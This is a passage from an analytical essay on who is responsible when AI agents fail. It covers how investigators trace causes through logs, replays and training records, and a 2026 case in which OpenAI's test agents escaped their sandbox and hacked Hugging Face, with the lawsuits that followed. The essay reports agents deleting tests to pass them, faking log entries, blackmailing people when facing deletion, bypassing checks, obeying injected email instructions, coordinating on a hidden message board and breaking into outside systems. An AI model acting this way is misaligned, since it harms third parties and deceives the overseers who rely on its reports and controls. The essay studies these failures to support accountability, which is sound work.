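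Kiener argues that a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. In one of his examples, an engineer's software speeds a car up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather, and the owner has fitted tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds that the engineer and the owner must each answer for the whole crash, although one may have a stronger duty to do so. A hundred contributors could each owe the victims an answer, so Kiener describes the problem as an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

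How much blame each person deserves depends on what they knew and what they could change. An engineer who reported a flaw but could not stop the release deserves little or none. A deployer that gave the agent control of the clinic's clock and kept no backup may deserve some, even in the case of Cedar.

A manager at Alder might say that a rival would have released a worse agent if Alder had waited. This fails as an excuse, just as an assassin cannot excuse himself by pointing to a second assassin who also fired. It could justify the release if Alder's agent really was safer and releasing it early did not make the rival hurry. But every developer in a race can make this argument, and they cannot all be more careful than their rivals. Pressure to keep up excuses junior staff more than it excuses the executives who help to set the pace.

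### A guilty company with innocent members

The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that an organisation can be responsible for a decision in a way that its individual members are not. His argument uses a puzzle about voting. Suppose a company releases an agent only if failures are rare, any harm would be small and customers could undo it. Three managers vote on each condition separately.

| | Failures are rare | Harm would be small | Customers could undo it | Would release it |
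|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company releases an agent that every manager thinks it should withhold. If the managers voted honestly and saw only the results of the separate votes, the company decided to take a risk that no manager decided to take.

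The fault often lies with whoever designed the procedure, or with managers who should have noticed its effects. But the designer may have left years ago, after writing rules that suited a simpler product. The company can still review its rules, recognise that they are dangerous and change them, so it makes sense to blame the company if it doesn't.

British law came to accept something similar after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but a manslaughter prosecution of the company collapsed because the case against its senior managers was too weak. A 2007 statute allows a court to convict an organisation if a gross failure in how it managed its activities caused a death and senior management played a substantial part in that failure. Several individuals had also made serious mistakes in the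 ferry case, and blaming a company should not let such people avoid criticism.

### Blaming the AI

An AI system would deserve blame only if it understood that what it did was wrong and could act on that understanding. OpenAI's o3 may have met part of the first condition, since it described its plan to cheat as going against the user's intention. But a system could recognise that an action breaks a rule without understanding why the action matters to the person it harms.

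Sparrow adds that punishing a machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Retraining a model with penalties does not meet this condition. Goetze compares it to retraining a badly raised dog, which changes the dog's behaviour without treating the dog as a member of the moral community.

No one has settled whether any AI system could meet these conditions. If one did, its developer would not escape blame, since on Kiener's view one party can be fully responsible without being the only party responsible. The developer would also have to justify having made and sold something that could suffer.

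### Payment and blame come apart

The fourth premise is nearly true by definition if "fault" covers every kind of moral failing, because nobody deserves blame without one. But a developer can show that it broke no legal rule without showing that nobody there behaved badly.

The law can fairly make Cedar pay its clinic's patients under strict liability, because Cedar can insure against such losses or include them in its price. Nobody can insure against blame or pass it on to customers, and undeserved blame is itself an injury. Blame should therefore depend on evidence about what people knew and did. Criminal punishment expresses blame, so it should usually depend on such evidence too.

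There may also be no legal claim against someone who clearly deserves blame. Elm's founder behaved as badly as Birch's, but Elm injured nobody, so no patient can sue it for an injury. Colleagues, customers and journalists can still criticise Elm's founder, and they should not have to wait until a clinic without a backup buys the agent and a patient is injured.

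## How investigators can tell the cause of a failure

Until investigators know why the agent deleted the tests, nobody can apply the legal standards to the deletion or blame anyone fairly for it. An investigator can use seven questions to trace the event to its cause and then to the developer's conduct. The order matters because an investigator who begins with the developer's emails may spend months documenting what the developer knew about a different failure.

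### What did the system do?

The best evidence is the activity log, a record of everything that went into the agent and everything that came out. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to read it that borrows from aviation's methods for analysing human error. They sort causes into three groups:

- **System factors** are development choices, such as the training data, the reward and the developer's standing instructions.
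- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as a vague request or access to more tools than the job needs.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in the agent's work. It may overlook a message, misread it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly.

The deleted tests could involve all three: a training score that rewarded clean reports, permission to edit the test files, and a bad plan.

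Without a full log, an investigator may identify the failure but not its cause. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. As Ezell and colleagues explain, the public notices describe the attack but leave out the model's reasoning. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a user's request, or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Those causes would need different repairs.

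Investigators should treat an agent's written reasoning as a source of explanations to test, because it may not show why the agent acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating why models misbehave, describes experiments in which models facing deletion blackmailed people. Sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they resorted to blackmail, though many readers would blame an urge to survive. Training can also make reasoning less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding that penalising models for reasoning about reward hacking can lead them to hide the misconduct.

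The rest of the log may be false too if the agent could tamper with it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found faked entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. Records the agent could not reach, such as a hosting company's backups, are more reliable evidence.

### Does it happen again?

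To replay a session, investigators restore the original files and instructions, run the same model many times and count the failures. Suppose they replay the software firm's session 1,000 times and the agent deletes tests in 40 of them (these figures, like the others in this example, are invented). A single rerun would have a 96% chance of showing no deletion, so a developer that reran the job once and saw none would have learned almost nothing.

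The 40 failures show that the agent has a lasting tendency to delete tests in this situation. They also suggest that the developer could have discovered this tendency, because 100 trials of the same job would have had a 98% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one deletion. But the investigators already knew which job to run. Published tests of impossible exercises are better evidence of whether a careful developer would have thought of a job like this one.

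The 4% rate also doesn't measure how often the agent fails for customers in general. The investigators chose this session because it had gone wrong, and most jobs may give the agent no reason to delete anything. The rate doesn't prove a design defect either, since a court would still need to know whether a feasible change would have lowered it.

To replay a failure, investigators need the full transcript, a snapshot of the files, the exact model version and its settings. If the agent used a live website or database, they may have to simulate its replies, and a failure that depended on one unusual reply might not recur. Even if they replay the original conditions perfectly 1,000 times and see no failures, they can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%.

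The log may no longer exist when anyone asks for it. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also offered to store nothing by default for approved customers. A customer that notices a fault after two months may therefore have to rely on its own copy. It should save one immediately and ask the developer in writing to preserve the rest.

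### What makes it stop?

Investigators can look for causes by replaying the session with one element changed at a time. In the invented case, they first replace "make all the tests pass" with an instruction to stop and report any test the agent cannot pass honestly. They then restore the original instruction and try the previous version of the model.

| Replay | Deletions in 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|
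| Original session | 40 |
| Different instruction | 2 |
| Previous model version | 38 |

The fall from 40 failures to 2 is much too large to be chance, and it is strong evidence that the original instruction caused failures. If only 2 sessions in 1,000 fail with the new instruction, at least 38 of the 40 original failures, or 95%, would not have happened. Even with the least favourable sampling error in both counts, the share is about three-quarters, which is above the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually apply.

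The result also points to a simple alternative design. The developer could have put the new wording in the agent's standing instructions, or the software firm could have put it in its request, but the replays cannot show which of them should have done so. They show even less about whether either could have foreseen the failure, because the investigators wrote the instruction after learning what had gone wrong.

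The results for the two model versions, 40 and 38, differ by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. This gives no reason to blame the latest update, although a small effect is still possible. The design could still be at fault, because both versions may have learned the same behaviour from the same training. However, a claimant could no longer propose the previous version as the safer alternative. The comparison also weakens any claim by the developer that it could not have foreseen the failure. The tendency existed before the latest release, so the developer had more time to find it. Investigators would need to check the developer's records to learn whether anyone did.

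Replays also cannot show how to divide the blame. Suppose locking the test files reduces the deletions to zero. The instruction then accounts for 95% of the failures and the unlocked files for 100%, which adds up to 195% because most deletions needed both. A court should base each company's share of the loss on what that company ought to have done, because the 95% figure does not measure how much of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the instruction.

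Researchers have obtained similar results with real models. In one of the blackmail experiments, the prompt told Claude Opus 4.1 to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The wording clearly mattered, but 18% is still high, so a developer could not blame the prompt for everything.

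The post also describes a way to test a suspected motive. Kimi K2 Thinking had to make a small change to some software, but a check blocked the change because the software already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check against its instructions. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. The model bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as would be expected if it was avoiding the work. The researchers then looked for attempts to hide the shortcut and found none. They caution that the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood it.

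A design claim does not require proof of motive, but the choice of remedy may depend on the motive. If an agent deletes tests out of confusion, a filter that blocks the usual deletion commands may be enough. If it is working around an obstacle it understands, it may find a way past the filter, and the developer will need a stronger safeguard.

### Did training strengthen it?

Developers commonly save copies of a model at several stages of training. Investigators can run the same replays on each copy to see when the deletions began. If the rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 40 in 1,000 while the developer was training the model on coding exercises, the reward for those exercises is a likely cause. But the earlier copy may have deleted fewer tests because it lacked the skill to get that far, so investigators should also check how well each copy does ordinary tasks.

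Training records can distinguish causes that look identical in the customer's log. If attempts that deleted tests earned high scores, the failure is reward hacking. If deletions never earned a good score, but clean reports always coincided with working code, goal misgeneralisation is more likely. If the agent behaves well in sessions that resemble its training exercises but badly in sessions that resemble customers' jobs, the cause is distribution shift, perhaps along with one of the other two causes.

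The most direct test is an **ablation**, in which the developer removes the suspected data or reward, retrains the model and repeats the replays. METR recommends ablations for the most thorough investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They are expensive for a large model, and a cheaper experiment on a small one may give a different answer. Training also involves chance, so a single retrained model could delete fewer tests by luck.

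METR also wants investigators to be able to use a less expensive method, searching the training data for similar incidents with an AI classifier. Thousands of rewarded deletions would be damaging evidence against the developer. A search that found none would be weaker evidence in the developer's favour, because the classifier might miss deletions that look like routine tidying.

### Do comparable systems do it?

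Investigators can give the same job to rival agents, but either result can help both sides. If all the agents delete tests at a similar rate, the danger was easy to foresee, but the claimant has less evidence that a safer design was feasible. If only the agent under investigation deletes tests, the claimant can cite the rivals as safer designs, but the developer can say that the industry had no warning.

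METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* helps investigators establish whether a developer had notice of a risk. It lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. METR began the collection for a risk assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Now that the list is published, a developer can hardly claim that such conduct was unknown. However, neither the list nor users' public complaints can be used to measure how often agents misbehave.

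Broad categories can also make different failures look alike. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes involving the same automated vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database could record both as collisions caused by distribution shift. An investigator who relied on that label might assume that a fix for one problem would also fix the other.

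In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the European Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could be found defective because it belonged to a group with an abnormally high failure rate, without proof that the particular device was faulty (Mondaq, *Defective by Design*). This reasoning suits AI models well, since copies of a model are even more alike than pacemakers. A claimant would still have to establish the normal failure rate.

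### What did the developer know?

To establish what the developer had discovered before the accident, investigators need dated records: test reports, monitoring alerts, customer complaints and the change log for each version. A replay run after the accident shows only what the developer could have discovered.

Hindsight is the main danger when investigators read a developer's past alerts. Suppose the developer's monitors produced 5,000 alerts in the year before the accident, and three mentioned deleted tests. Anyone who knows about the accident will notice those three. A fairer method is to mix them into a sample of the other alerts, give the sample to engineers who have not heard about the accident, and ask which alerts need action. If most of the engineers pick out the three, the warning was clear. The engineers may still be influenced by what people have learned since the alerts, so they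 should also see what researchers had published by that date.

An empty file may mean that the developer looked for problems and found none, or that it never looked. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents fully. A court should therefore ask for the list of tests the developer ran as well as the results. If the list includes no test in which cheating was the easiest way to succeed, the lack of bad results is no defence.

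### What would the safer option have cost?

Investigators can use the same replays to measure a safeguard's drawbacks. Suppose the agent repaired the fault honestly in 700 of the 1,000 original sessions and in 640 of the sessions with the new instruction. The instruction prevented 38 deletions but also led to 60 fewer successful repairs. If each missed repair takes a programmer an hour and each deletion loses a customer two days of orders, the instruction is well worth having.

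That comparison is biased in the safeguard's favour because it comes from a job in which the agent had a reason to cheat. On ordinary jobs, there may be almost no deletions to prevent, but the instruction may still make the agent stop unnecessarily. Investigators also need a sample of ordinary jobs, weighted by how often customers request them. They should count every kind of cheating, not only deletions.

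### Investigators who need permission

The developer usually holds the model, the training records and the most complete logs. In July 2026, METR urged companies to record incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that the researchers would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

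METR's investigation at OpenAI, which began at the end of that month, was of the narrower kind. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and its scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Three researchers spent six days on site. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the engagement. There was so much material that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and made mistakes.

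OpenAI also invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data when they found gaps, which significantly changed the report. METR took no payment and stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report disclosed. But it admitted that its wish not to deter companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that nobody should call such a report independent while future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The criticism is fair and supports giving investigators legal powers, but it does not justify discarding the report's findings.

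Withdrawing a dangerous model is often sensible, but it prevents investigators from rerunning the model to reproduce the failure. However, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and did not say it had destroyed it, so a regulator with the right powers could still order supervised tests on an isolated computer.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, whose argument appears in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, propose the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, as a model for a federal AI investigator. The NTSB can compel evidence, question employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Arnold and Llerena write that no American agency has both the authority and the expertise to do the same for AI. They would limit investigations to incidents that meet clear triggers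 and would protect some confidential information.

An agency that investigates AI failures would also need a rule about which of its findings can be used in lawsuits. The NTSB's regulations let litigants use its investigators' factual reports but not the board's conclusions about the cause. A similar rule would suit AI, because replays and analysis can be too expensive for a claimant to repeat. METR, for example, estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. Claimants could use the agency's logs and failure counts, and the court would reach its own conclusion about fault.

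The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice called for reports to include the chain of events and a "root cause analysis", but Ezell and colleagues observed that the EU had not explained how to conduct one or what information to use. A developer could therefore conclude that "the user's instruction was unclear" without trying another instruction. When the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 73 adds a useful safeguard. Before informing the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

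### Evidence that a court can demand

A claimant lacks an investigator's powers but can seek evidence through the courts. American litigants can demand relevant documents from each other before trial. In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive lets a court order disclosure once the claimant has made a plausible case, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. Article 9 limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets.

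Under this rule, a developer would probably have to hand over logs, test reports and complaints, but it is less clear whether the developer would have to run 1,000 new replays. Under the Directive's recitals, a defendant may have to create documents by compiling evidence it already has, but a replay produces new evidence. Courts could avoid the problem by appointing an expert to run the replays, if national procedure allows it.

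The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 of the Directive makes this easier by requiring the court to presume a defect in any of three situations, which the National Law Review lists. The Directive does not cover the customer's lost orders, so the examples concern a person whose agent deleted family photographs.

| Ground for presuming a defect | Example |
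|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The developer has the session's log but refuses to produce it |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule | The law requires approval before deletions, and the agent did not ask |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | The owner asked the agent to sort the photographs, and it erased them |

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. One recital gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Replays could be very useful for showing this likelihood. If an agent made 40 deletions in 1,000 replayed sessions, but only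 two when the instruction was changed, that would be good evidence that its design contributed to the loss, even if nobody could trace the deletions to particular weights.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show that a failing disk had destroyed the photographs before the session began. If it cannot, it may lose the case even though nobody has found out why the agent erased them. That is a reasonable way to decide who pays, but the developer still will not know what to repair, nor will other companies know what to look for.

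The first presumption also has a loophole. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has, so a developer that stored no log has none to withhold. The claimant could fall back on the rule for excessively difficult cases, but would then have to show, without the best evidence, that a defect was likely. A legal duty to keep logs for a fixed period, at least for agents that can delete files or spend money, would close the loophole. It would also require storing more of customers' private data, so the period should be no longer than people typically need to notice the damage and complain.

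## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, so the company could use the same defence as the developer of the agent that deleted the tests. Much of the evidence for checking that defence comes from OpenAI itself, which published a technical report on 26 August that gives dates for what the agents did, what its staff noticed and what they decided.

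The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and on a research model it did not intend to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI meant the agents to stay in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face by combining previously unknown software flaws with login credentials left exposed online. They copied four private code repositories. They also reached five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

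### What OpenAI's staff knew and decided

From May, agents left notes for one another on an internal service that existed only to supply software packages. OpenAI calls these notes a message board.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
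| 27 June | An alert reported agents scanning the research network, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service | Took the service offline and began repairs |
| 7 July | | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | |
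| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led staff to connect the agents with the intrusion | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

The advice of 27 June is easier to defend than the decision to restart the tests. A hacking test naturally sets off security alerts, and the responders may have believed that the agents could reach only OpenAI's own network. Another team had seen agents on the internet a month earlier, but the responders may not have known that. By 5 July, responders had proof that agents had taken over a service outside their sandbox, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days later.

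OpenAI responded to the takeover by rebuilding the service, blocking the flaws it had found and reporting one to the software's maker. The rebuilt service stopped three early attempts to reach outside addresses, but by the early hours of 8 July, agents were back on the internet. Repairing the known flaws gave little reason for confidence, because the agents had just shown that they could find unknown ones. A court would want to know whether anyone had tried to break out of the repaired sandbox before the restart, and why the tests could not wait. The research model was not going on sale, so waiting would have delayed research more than any release.

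OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. This is a limited excuse in court because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. It matters more for moral blame, since a leader who never heard about the message board did not ignore a warning. That leader may still deserve blame for running hacking tests without a reliable way to receive such warnings.

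OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also calculates that its current monitoring, which checks the agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that better monitoring was possible, but weaker evidence that OpenAI should have had it in July, because the company improved the monitoring after learning what to look for.

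### What training had rewarded

OpenAI also looked for causes in the research model's training, and found that cheating had increased as training went on. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program that it could use but not read. It found a way to access the original, copied it and earned a positive reward. Agents also increasingly probed the computer systems around them, particularly when the tools they expected did not work, and some of this probing earned rewards too. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

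The test itself gave agents a reason to look elsewhere. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The other 700 tasks supplied only 7%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This very strong association fits the earlier arithmetic for impossible exercises, but it does not show that impossible tasks were the cause. OpenAI found that agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, and they presumably worked longest on the tasks they could not solve. Some of the 198 tasks may also be very hard rather than impossible. Investigators could separate these explanations by rerunning the test without the unsolved tasks, or with the same tasks and a strict time limit.

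Staff had made several of the choices that mattered. They trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and in the test they let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can. The choice to carry on in May and June may also have affected the model. The research agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July had been trained while the first board, and the internet access it helped with, were still available. OpenAI could repair the service in two days, but this did not undo anything the model had learned from using it.

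### A rare confluence of a common problem

OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. In the same report, OpenAI says that reward hacking is a long-standing problem, present in all current frontier language models. Both statements can be true, because agents often cheat but seldom break into another company to do it. But calling the incident rare and unexpected is a much weaker defence when the underlying problem is long-standing and widespread.

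A confluence of events is very unlikely only if the events are uncommon and unrelated. Suppose each of the three events has a 1 in 10 chance. If they are independent, all three happen together in 1 in 1,000 tests on average. If the first makes each of the others 90% likely, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's findings suggest that the three events were linked in this way. Agents that could not solve a task kept working, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to find the message board.

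Not all three were a surprise. OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence. The test's builders had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. If they said so before July, that would count heavily against OpenAI. The 27 June responders knew about the message board.

How foreseeable the attack was depends, as before, on how one describes it. Nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face on 11 July. A more useful description is that agents which cannot solve a task will leave the sandbox to look for the answer. That description directly suggests the precaution of not running the tests until the sandbox is secure, and OpenAI had direct evidence of this behaviour by 5 July. The flaw the agents used was unknown, but like the exploding lamp in *Hughes*, it was an unexpected route to an expected kind of harm.

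OpenAI's best answer is that until July its staff had seen agents attack only its own systems. It calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI may have discovered this only when it investigated afterwards. A court could accept that an attack on this scale was unforeseeable in May, but would find it much harder to accept that it was still unforeseeable by the restart on 7 July.

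### Whether a safer test was possible

After the incident, OpenAI gave agents the same hacking tasks with the instructions and tooling of Codex, the coding agent it sells. In preliminary experiments, this setup could cut the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 99%, compared with the plainer instructions OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI also ran Codex's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on records of the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session examined.

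A claimant would call this a reasonable alternative design for the test. OpenAI replies that it switches safeguards off on purpose to find out the most a model can do, so that it can design suitable protection before release. It says a model that refused to hack would look harmless even if a criminal could get round the refusals.

That is a good reason to leave out some safeguards, but not all. A filter that blocks hacking tasks would make a hacking test pointless. But an agent can obey an instruction to leave other people's systems alone and still attack the program it has been assigned. The instruction might make the agent more timid in general, which OpenAI could check by comparing scores on the 700 tasks that models have solved. A reviewer that steps in only when an agent tries to leave the sandbox should barely affect the measurement. OpenAI's reason therefore explains the missing filters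 much better than it explains the missing reviewer.

The experiments are limited as evidence because OpenAI designed them knowing what had gone wrong. It also changed the instructions and the tooling together, so the hundredfold fall does not show which of them helped. The fall is in each agent's chance of breaking out, and about 1,200 agents used the message board. If each had a hypothetical 1% chance, at least one would almost certainly break out, and it could tell the others how. If the chance fell to 0.01%, the probability that at least one of the 1,200 would break out would still be about 11% (1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰), assuming that they acted independently. Better instructions would have been worth having, but OpenAI would still have needed a secure sandbox and someone prepared to stop the test.

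### Misaligned agents or ordinary mismanagement

OpenAI's report treats the incident largely as misalignment, meaning that the models' behaviour departed from what the company intended. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reject that description in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They see a series of conventional failures in operations and security over the 64 days from the first warning on 26 May to the shutdown of the last copy of the research model on 29 July. They argue that starting an investigation by asking why a model misbehaved makes the failure look new and mysterious, which risks giving the company a defence. They would start with the decisions of the people who ran the tests.

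A negligence claim over the intrusion should begin with OpenAI's decision to restart the tests. If OpenAI had kept them off after 5 July, the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, and nobody would have needed to understand the agents' training to prevent it. It is much less certain that a different reward would have prevented the attack. A judge can also assess a decision to restart a test more easily than a graph of cheating during training.

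"Design Defects and Emergent Misbehaviour" goes too far in saying there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI could switch them off, and eventually did, but its attempt to contain them while they ran lasted about a day. An account based on the model also need not favour the company. OpenAI's review found that its training had rewarded cheating and probing, which is an admission about how it built the model.

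The two accounts also imply different fixes. A better sandbox protects outsiders from OpenAI's tests, but not a customer who gives an agent internet access and a task it cannot finish. For that customer, the tendency the model learned in training matters more. Investigators therefore need to use the diagnostic questions already described to examine both what the model had learned and what managers did.

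Nguyen and colleagues consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. If people who could have stopped the tests heard those alarms before 7 July, they would resemble Alder's founder, who released an agent despite a tester's warning. If the researchers raised the alarms later, the alarms may be evidence about OpenAI's culture, but not that anyone ignored a warning before the attack.

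### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST's founder called the company the obvious potential plaintiff and said his group sued because Hugging Face was not acting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

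LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to do so. It is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge unlawful business practices. It also cites section 1714.46, which bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants a court order but no damages. No ruling has been reported.

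The main obstacle to the claim under the computer crime law is that the law requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly", and section 1714.46 does not supply that knowledge. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. In federal law, wilful blindness means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. The events of 5 July gave OpenAI reason to expect more break-outs, but its repairs suggest that it was trying to prevent them. No published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. These facts make a better case for negligence than for knowing access.

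LASST must also show that it lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the incident. That may be enough, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's highest court accepted that an organisation can sue over staff time it spent responding to an unfair practice, as long as it did not spend that time on the lawsuit.

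Even if LASST wins, its main proposed order might change little, because it would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. OpenAI could say that it never did so knowingly. An order to run hacking tests offline, or to stop a test after a break-out, would be easier to enforce.

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. According to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders that change how OpenAI works, civil penalties, and the surrender of any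 profits from the alleged practices.

The claim about deception may be easier to prove than the claim about danger. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If OpenAI promised safety while concealing serious incidents it knew about, the state does not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may have an innocent explanation, such as having found many of the incidents only recently or having thought them too minor to announce, so the dates and severity of the undisclosed incidents will matter.

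Public nuisance requires a threat to the public, but the agents mainly harmed one company. Bonta answers that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and institutions, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld public nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. Bonta would similarly have to show what OpenAI knew, so the alerts of June and July matter here too.

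OpenAI objects that the suit unfairly singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", as quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Other developers do face litigation. Four nonprofits sued OpenAI and four other companies on 12 November, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). The objection hurts OpenAI on foreseeability, because a competent developer should expect a danger that every major developer has identified. OpenAI's spokesman also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, which are relevant to whether a court needs to order further changes, but not to whether the company was careless in July.

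The penalties could be small. Xinhua puts them at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. It would be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders probably matter more than the penalties. No ruling has been reported in this case either.

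### Whether an unsold model can be a defective product

The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing "a dangerous product", but neither suit depends on products liability. That is probably sensible, because Section 402A applies to sellers of a product, and the 1998 Restatement to those who sell or otherwise distribute one. The research model stayed inside OpenAI, where a few employees used it. Florida, by contrast, could include strict liability in its suit over ChatGPT, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) notes, because the public uses ChatGPT.

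Hugging Face could argue that the distinction is arbitrary, because a bystander suffers the same harm whether or not the dangerous object was for sale. But two of the usual reasons for strict products liability are weaker here. OpenAI had not put the research model on the market, so nobody relied on a decision to do so. OpenAI also cannot add the cost of accidents to the price of something it does not sell, although it could recover the cost through its other products. A court would more naturally treat the test as an activity and ask whether OpenAI ran it carefully. The new European Directive also covers products "put into service", which may not require a sale, but it compensates only natural persons, not companies such as Hugging Face.

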